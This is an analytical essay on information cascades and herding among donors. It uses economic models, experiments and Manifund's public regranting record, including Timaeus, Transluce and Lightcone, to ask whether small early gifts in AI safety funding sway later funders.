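The original paper assumes that a donor who sees even odds decides by tossing a coin. A second gift is then weaker evidence, because it may only reflect the toss, and the cascade is wrong about 25% of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the research since 1992, that a little overconfidence would reduce the error to 16%. A second donor who slightly overrates his own evidence follows it instead of tossing a coin, so later donors can infer what he knew from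 his choice.

Banerjee's model has many options instead of two, which is closer to choosing one charity from a long list. Only one option is worth anything. Some people have no information, and others have a tip but don't know whether it is exactly right or meaningless. Choosing an option close to the right one earns nothing, so it can make sense to copy someone's exact choice. The crowd can settle on a worthless option even when some people had the right tip.

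Neither model was about charity, but the reasoning also applies to donations. A research proposal listed on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a fundraising model in which every donor has noisy private evidence and can see earlier gifts. It predicts that a cascade is likely.

### What copying costs

A donor who relies only on private evidence is wrong 30% of the time, and a donor late in the line who copies does much better. But copying does worse than pooling all the donors' evidence. If 21 donors each acted on their own evidence, the majority would be wrong about 3% of the time.

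| How often each donor's evidence is right | Error of one donor alone | Error of a cascade | Error of a majority of 21 independent donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 40% | 32% |
| 60% | 40% | 31% | 17% |
| 70% | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| 80% | 20% | 6% | 0.1% |

Suppose 21 donors consider 100 groups, half of them strong, and each donor's evidence about a group is right 70% of the time. If the donors act independently, a strong group gets about 15 gifts on average and a weak one about 6, so the program officer could usually tell the two apart by counting gifts. If the donors copy one another, most groups get gifts from nearly everyone or from almost no one. About 8 of the 50 weak groups attract nearly all the donors, and about 8 of the 50 strong ones attract hardly any.

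The copying donors send less of their money to weak groups than the independent donors do. But their record of gifts is much less useful to the program officer, and that matters more if the officer's grant is far larger than all the donors' gifts combined.

The order in which people decide also matters. If the first two people have favorable evidence and the next two have unfavorable evidence, all four give, and so does everyone after them. If the same four people decide in the opposite order, nobody gives.

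A well-informed first donor can make the result worse. Suppose the respected researcher goes first and her evidence is right 71% of the time, while everyone else's is right 70% of the time. A second donor with unfavorable evidence should follow her, because hers is slightly better, and so should every later donor. Everyone then relies on one person's evidence and is wrong 29% of the time, compared with 16% if she had been no better than the others. If the others are still right 70% of the time, later donors are better off having her go first only if she is right more than about 84% of the time.

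In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues call people like her "fashion leaders." They mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from following senior ones. Early public giving in AI safety often goes in the opposite order, with the best-known person's name appearing first.

Donors who expect to copy also have little reason to investigate. The third donor in the example will give regardless of what she finds, so even an hour spent reading the group's work would not help her decide. The model assumes that gathering private evidence takes no effort or money. If it takes even a little, people eventually stop gathering it.

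### Amounts, reasons and new evidence

A cascade hides evidence because donors choose only whether to give. A donor who can choose any amount reveals more. Suppose each donor gives $10,000 if certain that the group is strong, nothing if certain that it is weak, and a proportional amount in between. The first donor gives $7,000 if her evidence is favorable and $3,000 if it is not. After a first gift of $7,000 and a second of about $8,400, the third donor gives about $9,300 if her evidence is favorable and $7,000 if it is not. Later donors can work out her evidence from the amount, so they keep learning.

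Round numbers can stop donors from learning from the size of earlier gifts. If donors can give only $0, $5,000 or $10,000, the first donor gives $5,000 whether she would have preferred to give $7,000 or $3,000. Later donors learn nothing from her gift, and they all give $5,000 too. With steps of $2,500, she would give either $7,500 or $2,500, and later donors could learn from the amount again.

In the survey's version of this problem, a project is worth either 0 or 1 and people choose a number between them. When evidence is right 70% of the time, increasing the number of choices from three to five cuts the typical error from 0.5 to less than 0.2. When it is right only 51% of the time, 49 choices are no better than three. Real donation amounts are also harder to interpret, because other donors rarely know how rich the giver is.

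If every donor also published their reasons, later donors would have all the evidence and would eventually reach the right answer. The third donor's reasons might be the most useful if she gives despite unfavorable evidence, because her gift looks like support and the next donor wouldn't otherwise learn what worried her.

New public evidence can also break even a long cascade. Suppose forty people have given and someone then publishes a critical review as reliable as one donor's private evidence. The forty gifts contain only two donors' worth of evidence, so the review lowers the odds in the group's favor from 49:9 to 7:3. The next donor with unfavorable private evidence is back at even odds and declines. But a donor who mistakes the forty gifts for forty separate judgments will think the review hardly matters. AI safety groups also get few independent reviews, so a mistaken cascade may last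 a long time.

An unusually well-informed donor, such as someone who used to work at the group, might break the chain of copying sooner. Suppose this person's evidence is right 95% of the time. If it is unfavorable, the chance that the group is strong falls to about 22% even after two gifts, and this person declines. According to the survey, the crowd eventually gets the answer right if some people have evidence of almost unlimited strength. In practice, this may take so long that nobody could tell slow learning from none.

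### Do people really ignore what they know?

Laboratory experiments follow the model closely. The experimenter picks one of two states at random and gives each participant a private signal of known reliability. Participants guess the state in turn, after seeing earlier guesses, and earn money if they are right. An early test by Anderson and Holt in 1997 seemed to support the theory strongly. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, then tested whether people were really calculating the odds. They found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better than such calculation did.

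Later evidence supports this doubt. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker 2010) combined data from 13 experiments. When participants would have earned more by following others, they stuck with their own clue in most cases. The average participant went against the clue only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above even odds would have been enough to make switching the more profitable choice.

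Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found that Weizsäcker's analysis overstated the problem. Weizsäcker had estimated from the data how reliable the clues were, although the experimenters had set the true figures and made them public. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true figures with a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. They found that participants followed others in 60% of the cases where it paid to do so, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and trusted their own clue in 92% of the cases where that paid. Participants lost little by their mistakes, which they usually made when the two choices were almost equally good. They still earned 87% of what they could have when it paid to follow others, and 93% when it paid to trust their own clue.

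Participants who trust themselves too much may lose a little money, but they help the people after them. In the donor example, suppose everyone waits for a lead of three gifts or refusals, instead of two, before ignoring their own evidence. The eventual cascade is then wrong about 7% of the time instead of 16%. The extra evidence comes from donors who go against the first two, which makes them more likely, on average, to be wrong than if they had followed.

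This suggests that ordinary donors may be less prone to cascades than the theory predicts. But the participants in these experiments had no reason to think the person before them was an expert. A donor who sees a famous researcher's name might defer much sooner. Experience doesn't necessarily keep people from copying mistakes. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites field experiments in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals.

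### What happens after a random head start?

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether early success causes later success. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes three possible explanations for why some people and projects become so much more successful than others: luck, people backing what is already popular, or real quality that others notice only gradually. A project with many early backers may be better than the rest, but researchers can rule out this explanation by choosing at random who gets early help.

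In 2014, Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues picked 200 new, unfunded projects on Kickstarter, a website where people raise money for creative projects, and gave money to a random 100 of them, according to the State University of New York. Gaskell reports in *Success breeds success with crowdfunding* that other people later gave to 70% of the projects the researchers had funded and 39% of the others. The researchers chose at random, so their gifts were no evidence of quality, yet the gifts raised a project's chance of attracting another backer by 31 percentage points. More than four in ten of the funded projects that found another backer would probably have found none without the gift.

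*Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) reports that doubling the initial funding in a second study did not double the effect. One of the researchers, Soong Moon Kang, said that the initial boost was what mattered. This is encouraging for someone planning to give a few thousand dollars. But the experiment measured whether any later gift arrived, and an AI safety group that needs $600,000 cannot do much with one more small donation.

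Experiments that measured whether projects reached their funding goals found the opposite effect. Koning and Model (2014) and Zaggl and Block (2019) made a small first contribution, such as $5, to some crowdfunding campaigns, which were then significantly less likely to reach their goals than campaigns that received nothing. In *Herding in equity crowdfunding*, Åstebro, Fernández and colleagues (2024) suggest that a tiny gift makes a campaign look like it has started badly, so later visitors stay away. A first gift could plausibly have both effects, attracting a few more small donors while making the goal look further away.

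Early popularity also has small effects in some settings. As part of the 2014 study, the researchers added a dozen signatures to randomly chosen petitions on Change.org. *Success breeds success in collective political behavior* describes a repetition of that experiment in which petitions with more early signatures attracted slightly more later ones. Signing a petition is free and most people already have an opinion on the subject, so they may have less reason to learn from others.

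People respond to an early gift even when it is given at random and contains no information, but that doesn't show they are foolish to do so. As National Geographic points out, early advantages outside the experiment may go to better projects, and later success may amplify a real difference. A Kickstarter visitor who follows early backers could be right more often than one who ignores them, even though the researchers' gifts were misleading.

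Researchers need to run the same market several times to find out how much early luck can change the final ranking. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this in 2006 with songs by little-known bands. They divided people among separate online markets offering the same songs, where listeners could see how often others in their own market had downloaded each one. A song could be a hit in one market and do poorly in another. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the correlation between the markets' popularity rankings as positive but very low.

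Salganik and colleagues also had a group of listeners who could not see what others had downloaded, and used their choices to measure quality. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could do well or badly. If AI safety funding works similarly, copying will seldom ruin an outstanding group or rescue a hopeless one, and will matter most for the many groups in between. But listeners can judge a song within minutes, whereas donors have no such direct way to judge an AI safety group's impact, so quality may protect even very good groups less than it protects very good songs.

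### Winning a grant by a narrow margin

Professional reviewers might rely less on earlier success than people browsing a website do. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied recent PhDs who applied for early-career grants of €250,000 in the Netherlands. The funder ranked the applications and gave grants to those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff had almost identical scores, so luck largely decided which of them won. Bol and colleagues compared what happened to the two groups afterward.

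| | Just below the cutoff | Just above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much grant money as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the first grant. They did not publish more papers or receive more citations, so the first grant does not seem to have helped them win more funding by improving their measurable output.

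Part of the gap arose because the losers applied less often. If they had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%, which still leaves a large gap. Among those who did apply, 44% of the winners succeeded, compared with 25% of the losers. Reviewers may have been impressed by the earlier award, or the first grant may have given winners the time to write a better proposal. Bol and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

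The Dutch gap may also be unusually large. Across 14 funding programs in Europe and North America, about 20% of applicants who narrowly won an early grant won a later one, compared with 18% of those who narrowly missed out. Early winners applied more often, but there was no clear sign that reviewers favored them. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports that early-career medical grants in the United Kingdom led to more research income later but made no other difference to academic output in the sample as a whole. Women who won grants did improve their citations and influence, so the money may have helped them do better work.

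An early refusal can discourage a young AI safety group's founders as well as later funders. A $5,000 gift from a researcher the founders admire might persuade them to apply for the $600,000 grant. They would then be more likely to get it, even though the program officer had learned nothing from the researcher's name.

### Did the award send a signal, or did the money help?

Technology grants offer a better way to separate the effect of money from that of reputation, because outside investors decide on later funding. The economist Sabrina Howell's 2019 report for the US Department of Energy used the department's rankings of small firms that applied for research grants between 1995 and 2013. Like the Dutch study, it compared firms just above and just below the cutoff. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014) found that an award raised a firm's chance of later getting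 venture capital from 10% to 19%.

Howell thinks the money itself explains most of the effect, rather than investors' trust in the department's judgment. Research Money's *Using research findings to design a better SBIR for Canada* summarizes the reasons. The effect of a first award grew over time, whereas a signal should matter most when the news is fresh. A second, later award seemed to provide no further signal. Most of the 347 grant recipients surveyed had spent the money on research and development, though they were free to use it for other things, and those who had used it to develop their technology were more likely to raise venture capital. The grants apparently let firms build something that investors could examine.

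The European Union accidentally created a more direct test. From 2014 it offered small firms research grants of up to €2.5 million, and experts scored every application. Many good applications went unfunded only because the money ran out. These firms received a certificate, the Seal of Excellence, which they could show to other funders. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) covers 14,904 applications, of which 719 won a grant and roughly 36% earned only the seal.

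Winning a grant more than doubled a firm's chance of raising private equity. Most of this increase came from firms that patented something after the competition, which again suggests that the money helped them produce something investors could judge. Firms that received only the seal did no better than other firms without a grant, so expert approval without money doesn't seem to have helped them.

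That result counts against the idea that a small gift can attract large ones through its signal alone. The researcher's $5,000 resembles the seal more than the grant, because it pays for very little work. But unlike the EU, which gave up nothing by awarding a seal, she spends her own money, and she chooses only a few groups. More than 5,000 applications earned a seal, so it did not make a firm stand out. Investors could also tell from the seal that the firm had failed to get the grant. Some older studies of technology grants concluded that awards do act as signals, so the question is not completely settled.

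A small gift can still produce new evidence of a group's quality if the work it funds is cheap enough. For example, if $5,000 pays for the computing power the group needs to run its first test, a program officer can look at the results, whoever gave the money.

### When following others is sensible

Investors and lenders who follow others sometimes consider why those others put money in. In a 2012 study of Prosper, an American site where people lend money to one another, Zhang and Liu found that the more a loan request had already raised, the more it raised the next day, even after accounting for fixed differences between requests. Early funding had a stronger effect when the borrower had an obvious weakness, such as a poor credit grade, apparently because lenders reasoned that others must have had a good reason to overlook it. It had less effect when friends had endorsed the borrower, because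 the endorsements could explain the funding.

The program officer can reason in the same way. If the researcher backs a fashionable group run by her former students, her gift has many possible explanations. If she backs an unknown group whose approach she has criticized, she probably found something that changed her mind. The second gift should change the officer's view of the group more, even though the amount and the donor are the same.

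Åstebro and colleagues found similar signs of careful inference on the investment site Seedrs. They studied 69,699 pledges to 710 campaigns from 2012 to 2016. Investors got their money back if a campaign missed its funding goal. When the most recent pledge was twice as large, the next one was about 10.6% larger, or £127 more on an average pledge of £1,202. Pledges were also smaller and less likely after a long gap between pledges. These patterns fit a model in which investors rationally learn from one another, and fit poorly with the idea that people simply follow the crowd.

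Sensible investors can still produce bad results. In the model, many profitable projects fail because they start slowly, while fewer bad projects succeed through a lucky start. This happens because investors can see pledges but not the people who looked and decided not to invest. A week without pledges could mean that nobody visited, or that ten people visited and disliked the project. Investors reasonably become a little more pessimistic, and a few quiet weeks can make a good campaign fail.

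AI safety donation pages likewise list the people who gave but not those who considered giving and declined. If the researcher is the only donor after five months, the program officer can't tell whether other experts turned the group down or never heard of it. A list of gifts can also suggest unanimous support even when most of the people who investigated said no.

The timing of a gift may also be informative. The economist Shannon Liu (2020) modeled why some Kickstarter backers act early while others wait, and found support for the model in data from the site. In the model, only people whose private evidence is favorable enough pledge in the first of two periods. If enough of them do, others follow in the second. An early gift therefore deserves more weight than a late one, because the early donor had less chance to copy.

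But donors who wait can learn from others without doing the research themselves, so too many people may hold back, as in Andreoni's model of lead donors. A few donors willing to go first may therefore help the field, provided they act on their own evidence.

### Copying when nobody learns the outcome

Cascade theory fits AI safety unusually well because donors in the model see earlier choices but never see results. Lenders on Prosper do see whether borrowers repay or default, so their good judgment is weak evidence that AI safety donors will judge as well.

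Grant reviewers are a closer comparison because they also judge promising people before the results exist, and they see who has won awards before. The Dutch results show that an almost meaningless difference in scores can grow into a large lead, though the smaller gap elsewhere shows that this is not inevitable. Investors who ignored the Seal of Excellence could study a firm's technology and expected to profit if they judged it correctly. A program officer doesn't stand to profit in this way and may be more tempted to rely on someone else's approval.

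Private evidence in AI safety may also be right much less than 70% of the time. At 55%, copying is barely better than one donor judging alone, and it would take roughly 350 independent donors for the majority to be wrong only 3% of the time. Few young organizations will have that many people examine their work.

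## What does the public record of small gifts in AI safety show?

Manifund provides the best public evidence on whether AI safety donors follow one another. It publishes its regrantors' grants, including the regrantor's name, the amount and usually the reasons.

When Manifund launched its regranting program in 2023, it had 14 regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000, which they could spend without asking a committee. One anonymous donor had supplied $1.5 million. Regrantors can look for projects themselves or choose from proposals on the site, where anyone can comment or donate. Staff check each grant and can veto it, but Manifund promises to "strongly defer" to the regrantor's judgment.

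Most regrantors work in AI safety. Manifund lists Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind; Ethan Perez, who leads a safety team at Anthropic; and Joel Becker, who works at the evaluation group METR. A program officer would probably recognize their names.

According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects by July 2026. The average grant was about $15,000, but about half of those made from April 2025 to June 2026 were for $5,000 or less, so gifts like the researcher's are common. One regrantor, Ryan Kidd, who runs the MATS training program, made 11 more gifts worth about $61,000 between July and November.

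### How often regrantors back the same project

In those 15 months, regrantors made 146 grants to 88 projects, and 25 of the projects had two or more regrantors. For 17 of the 25, all the regrantors first gave in the same calendar month. For another five, the first gifts fell in neighboring months, and the other three had longer gaps.

Regrantors may make gifts this close together because they copy one another or, more simply, because projects ask for money when they need it. Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, warned that its funding would end in June 2025, and four regrantors gave to it that month. They may all have been responding to the deadline.

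Two people also account for most of the overlap. Kidd gave to 36 of the 88 projects, and Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, gave to 29. At least one of them backed 23 of the 25 projects that had several regrantors. People who make so many gifts will often fund the same project as someone else, whether or not they pay attention to each other.

Regrantors can also fund the same projects because they have similar tastes. Suppose two regrantors read the same 100 proposals, and 20 of them propose a kind of research they both like. Each funds half of those 20 and one in twenty of the other 80, for a total of 14. They will have about five projects in common without seeing each other's choices. If each had picked 14 at random, they would have about two in common.

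The dates are not precise enough to show whether regrantors copied one another. The public index gives only the month, and a payment can come long after the decision. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, recommended $10,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism about six months before the payment appeared in June 2026. Regrantors who seem to have given at the same time may have decided months apart, and the order of payments may not match the order of decisions.

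### Four projects with several backers

The sums and dates for four of these projects come from Manifund:

| Project | Regrantors' gifts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | June 2025: Larsen $10,000. December 2025: Mangla $50,000, Hobbhahn $25,000. January 2026: Bates $50,000 | $135,000 |
| A film about gradual disempowerment | August 2025: Leech $97,000, Chen $3,000 | $100,000 |
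| Forethought | February 2026: Nanda $200,000, Perez $100,000, Bates $50,000, Mangla $10,000, Kidd $5,000 | $365,000 |
| Transluce | March 2026: Nanda, Perez, Mangla and Kidd $10,000 each | $40,000 |

Lightcone runs online forums and an event venue called Lighthaven. Thomas Larsen gave to Lightcone about six months before anyone else on the list, so the other three had time to notice the gift. Larsen and Lauren Mangla both wrote that Lightcone had trouble getting money from the usual funders. But Mangla disclosed working at the AI Futures Project, Larsen's employer, which was collaborating with Lightcone on new projects. Mangla may have followed Larsen, or both may have formed their opinions through the same job.

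Hobbhahn's own reasons were that the researchers he mentored at MATS liked Lighthaven and that he had found it a great venue at conferences. This is private evidence about the building, not about whether Lightcone makes AI safer. He also thought that institutions, rather than many small donors, should fund it.

The film is about gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control of the world bit by bit as AI takes over more of what they do. Chen gave $3,000, which he called a "small initial offer." Gavin Leech, who co-founded the consultancy Arb Research, gave $97,000 in the same month. Leech wrote that he admired the filmmakers' work and could confirm their claim that they worked far more cheaply than a traditional studio. He paid in two parts, and the index, which lists the newest grants first, places Chen's gift between them. If that order is right, Leech had given $12,000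 before Chen gave anything, so Chen's gift can't have prompted all of Leech's.

Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, was already known and had respected backers. It said in its appeal that it had raised $5.2 million in the previous 12 months, and that Longview and Coefficient Giving had both evaluated it and recommended it to donors. Nanda had asked it to apply. Kidd's $5,000 was about 0.1% of what it had recently raised, so a program officer would learn almost nothing from the gift. Chen made this point about other large grants to established groups, whose quality he thought the community had already "priced in".

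The next month, four of Forethought's five regrantors gave to Transluce, which builds tools for understanding and testing AI systems. *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, Transluce's appeal, set a target of $11 million for the year, including $2 million through Manifund. Nanda and Perez had praised Transluce's work on the page around December 2025, about three months before the gifts appeared. The appeal already listed Perez as a public endorser of the lab, so his $10,000 gave other donors little new information about his opinion.

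The four identical amounts suggest that the regrantors agreed on a sum or copied the first gift, but people also often choose $10,000 because it is a round number. Their gifts had no visible effect on other donors on Manifund, which showed only one other donation, of $250, by June 2026. That left Transluce with about 2% of its $2 million target, though other donors may have given to it directly.

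### What regrantors rely on

The comments sometimes show how much a regrantor knew. When Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, he described his view as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues," especially Nate Rush. Larsen gave to a project on acausal interactions, the theory of how AI systems might coordinate without communicating, after asking several trusted people about the team. A program officer who reads Becker's comment and then asks Rush will get much of the same evidence twice.

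Some gifts followed very little investigation. Hobbhahn told applicants that he planned to spend less than five minutes on each grant. When he offered $3,000 to one project, he wrote that he had read nothing beyond the proposal and had not checked the person running it. He wrote of another that he had "not vetted the project in detail." These gifts may still have been worthwhile, because $3,000 is a small price for finding out whether an idea works. But a donor who saw only Hobbhahn's name might assume that an expert on AI evaluations had studied the project carefully.

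The size of a gift can also mislead, because it doesn't necessarily reflect how much the donor knows about the project. Kidd gave $2,000 to a site that tracks the accuracy of prediction markets, and called the figure somewhat arbitrary. He paid the whole cost of a training course in Australia because it was cheap and he knew the local talent better than other funders did. The largest of the three gifts, $25,000, went to a program for speculative research, which he admitted he didn't know how to evaluate and would rather leave to experts. He gave the minimum the program needed, partly so that other donors would have time to consider it.

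Hobbhahn openly intended one of his gifts as a signal. He gave $10,000 to Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for AI models, "as a sign of my support," and wrote that a large funder should give it hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Nanda and Kidd gave $20,000 each in the same month. Hobbhahn explained that he thought highly of the project because he had seen people improve several of the tests, which a program officer could then check.

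### Timaeus and its first four backers

The clearest example of one regrantor following another is from 2023, when Jesse Hoogland and several colleagues wanted to spend six months studying how a neural network's internal structure develops during training. Four regrantors gave them a total of $143,200, their first research funding, and the group became the nonprofit Timaeus. Evan Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland at MATS, gave the most. Kidd gave $20,000, Marcus Abramovitch gave $10,000, and Rachel Weinberg, who worked at Manifund, also contributed.

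Kidd wrote that Hubinger had endorsed Hoogland's research in the past and evidently still did, "as indicated by his recent regrant." Kidd had read several of the group's posts and watched some talks but felt he did not fully understand the research. He also had some evidence of his own, because Hoogland had impressed him at MATS. But Hubinger knew Hoogland through the same program, so Kidd's and Hubinger's evidence overlapped even before Kidd saw the first gift.

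It is less clear whether Weinberg followed Hubinger. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* (2026) credits Hubinger's funding and endorsement with persuading both Weinberg and Kidd to add money. Manifund's 2023 newsletter, *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, gives a different order of events, in which Weinberg was excited about the project and offered a 10% match that Hubinger then took up. If the newsletter is right, Weinberg thought well of the project before Hubinger gave, and that opinion should count as separate evidence.

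Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, counts backing from several regrantors, which Timaeus had, as further evidence that a project is worth funding. That is reasonable if each regrantor judged the project independently. In Timaeus's case, Kidd partly relied on Hubinger, and Weinberg may have too, so backing from all four was probably no stronger evidence than two or three independent judgments would have been.

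Later in 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Timaeus a much larger grant, of $455,000 according to Manifund or $500,000 according to Richardson. Hoogland was "pretty sure" that the earlier gifts had played a significant role, because other funders could see who was backing the group and why. Manifund (2025) thought the regrantors' public comments had likely helped. But the group's first proposal on Manifund shows that it had applied to the fund before it secured any money, so the gifts did not bring it to the fund's attention. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have won the larger grant anyway.

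Hoogland and Richardson could both be right. If the fund had a 60% chance of giving $455,000 without the earlier gifts and an 80% chance with them, the gifts would have added an average of $91,000. That would be a good return on Kidd's $20,000 if he deserved most of the credit, but a poor one on the full $143,200. Timaeus would still have been more likely than not to receive the grant without the gifts. Nobody knows the real percentages, and neither Manifund nor Hoogland, who was grateful for the money, is a neutral judge.

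Hoogland said the money also let the group start months earlier. Kidd gave partly because the group needed funds within a week to hire another research assistant. The fund may therefore have had more of the group's work to judge.

Timaeus later asked for $670,000 on Manifund and received $80,680, about an eighth, according to its *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026). It had planned four projects. One fed into a later paper, and another became a position paper and further research. Timaeus did not carry out the other two as planned, which it attributed to the shortfall and its own changing priorities, though someone outside the group completed a similar version of one of them. A donor trying to judge whether the $80,680 was well spent would find it hard to separate its results from those of the larger grants Timaeus was receiving at the same time.

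In 2025 Coefficient Giving made Timaeus two grants, of $2 million and $1.5 million. In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, which received the $160 million from Coefficient behind Manifund's 53-fold return. Of that money, $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The process took six weeks from the first conversation, which might suggest that Coefficient was relying on reputation.

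But by then Coefficient had funded Timaeus and could read several years of its papers, so it had little reason to care who had given $20,000 in 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the grant as support for an organization led by Geoffrey Irving, and about half of the founding team appears to have come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The 2023 gifts probably contributed to this grant mainly by helping Timaeus get started.

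### A $5,000 grant that followed a post

In one case the later funder explained how it found the project. In 2024 Leech sought $8,000 to $17,000 to update his overview of AI safety research, the survey that Richardson later reviewed. Nanda gave $8,000 and Kidd $1,000. Chen listed the overview in an online post about projects that needed small donors, and Matt Putz, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, replied that the post had "brought the funding opportunity to our attention." Open Philanthropy was planning to give $5,000.

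This is better evidence than Hoogland's account because it comes from the person who recommended the later money. It shows that publicity can bring a project to a large funder's notice, but not that the regrantors' gifts changed Putz's opinion of the overview. He agreed with "other commenters on Manifund" that it would be useful to newcomers, so he had read their comments, but he may have thought so before reading them.

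Open Philanthropy also decided for itself how much to support. It declined to fund a polished version for policymakers, which Leech had included in his larger budget. Its $5,000 was about half of what Leech had already raised, so this was not a case of a small gift attracting a large one.

Putz added that the overview would have been eligible under an open call for proposals. Chen had known about the call but assumed Open Philanthropy preferred grants above $100,000 and would take about three months to decide. Putz replied that his team made many smaller grants and would probably have decided much faster. If Leech had applied directly, he might have received the same $5,000 without any early donors.

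By Richardson's figures, the regrantors gave $9,000, Open Philanthropy $5,000 and other donors $12,000. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, thus provided about a fifth of the total, but Manifund later wrote in *Why self-fund your regranting* that Chen's post led it to "fund the rest."

Manifund's success stories also leave out the projects that received an early gift and then attracted no other funders. Manifund reports that Neuronpedia later got money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and others, but it picked that example in hindsight. A fairer test would compare projects that applied shortly before a regrantor's budget ran out with similar ones that applied shortly after. If the first group later raised more from other funders, the gifts would be a more likely cause, though researchers would still have to separate the effect of the regrantor's name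 from that of the money.

### Friends, colleagues and gifts to one's own project

Regrantors, the people they fund and later funders often know one another. Hobbhahn ran one of Manifund's early grantees before he became a regrantor. Leech received money from Nanda and Kidd for the overview in 2024. The next year he had his own budget, and he and Kidd gave to Apart Research in the same month. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* names Putz as a candidate and mentions that he funded the overview. When people in such a small group agree about a project, they may have discussed it before any of them gave.

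Many regrantors disclose these ties. Kidd gave $15,000 to an organization that helps people start AI safety groups, and wrote that he was its unpaid adviser, that one of its founders had been through MATS, and that it hoped to use an office he had co-founded. He wrote on another page that his future as a regrantor probably depended on whether the projects he funded succeeded. That gives him a reason to choose carefully, but also to praise his past choices to other funders. Another funder, who recommended $100 for a project through Manifund's Community Choice program and later another $1,500, disclosed on the project's page that they had been a close colleague and housemate of someone connected to the project.

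Manifund didn't choose every regrantor for their record of picking projects. In 2023 a commenter objected that Manifund had given a $50,000 budget to Weinberg, who was married to Chen and had little experience of grantmaking. Chen replied that both of them had budgets mainly so that they could test the website as users, and invited people to judge the grants themselves. The commenter found this more acceptable but still a little strange. Weinberg later became one of Timaeus's first four backers, so a later funder who assumed that Manifund had chosen all four for their expertise would have been wrong.

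Regrantors have the most direct conflict of interest when they fund their own work, which Manifund allows but examines more closely. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, spent $250,000 of his budget on a publishing platform the center was setting up. He was advising the project and later became its editor-in-chief. Richardson thought this was a reasonable use of the money but a poor use of regranting. Donors who admire the center's work could give to it directly, and Hendrycks's support for his own project gives no information to donors who trust him to spot other people's good projects.

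Hendrycks objected to Richardson's choice of example because the platform had been running for only a couple of weeks. He suggested using his earlier grant instead, which was for a set of questions that tests AI models for knowledge that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. That grant was similar but had had more time to show results, and Manifund later counted it among the program's best.

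## When does an early gift, or the lack of one, reduce later funding?

An early gift can reduce an organization's later funding. A program officer who sees that other donors already support the organization may give $600,000 to another group instead. If only one donor has given, the officer may wonder whether the others know of a reason not to.

### Why each funder would rather give last

Suppose two foundations have $600,000 each and share a first choice, the three-person group. The group needs $600,000 and could not use more. Each foundation also has its own second choice, which costs $600,000 too. Each foundation values funding for the group at 10 points, for its own second choice at 8, and for the other's second choice at 3.

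| Who pays for the group | Value to the first foundation | Value to the second foundation |
|---|---|---|
| The first foundation | 13 | 18 |
| The second foundation | 18 | 13 |
| Neither | 11 | 11 |

Each foundation would pay for the group if it knew the other would not, since 13 is better than 11. But each would much rather let the other pay. Both therefore have a reason to hide how much they like the group, or to quickly commit their money to their second choice and leave the group to the other. If both do this, the group gets nothing. *Philanthropic coordination*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same outcome, in which both donors' favorite charity goes unfunded.

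Announcing a gift early can lead other donors to give less. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes a donor who told GiveWell about a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor's limit was $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the $1 million toward its own target, it would have recommended that much less from everyone else, and SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million. If the donor had said nothing until the others had given, SCI would have received about $7.3 million. Telling GiveWell early could have canceled out the whole gift, so GiveWell agreed to set its target halfway between the two figures.

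People in effective altruism call this kind of offsetting "funging." According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016), the economist S. Nageeb Ali thought that if a large foundation always filled whatever gap other donors left, those donors might take a couple of years to realize that their gifts made no difference, and would then give elsewhere. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objects that a large funder shouldn't plan around this behavior before other donors have shown any sign of it.

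The researcher's $5,000 is too small to reduce the grant much. Even if the program officer subtracted all of it, the group would still get $595,000, and funders tend to prefer round numbers, so the officer might not subtract it at all. A $300,000 gift would be more likely to shrink the grant. Expected gifts could also reduce funding. An officer who thinks Anthropic employees will support interpretability groups in 2027 might fund something else now, even though the employees have promised those groups nothing.

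### What happens to private giving after a grant

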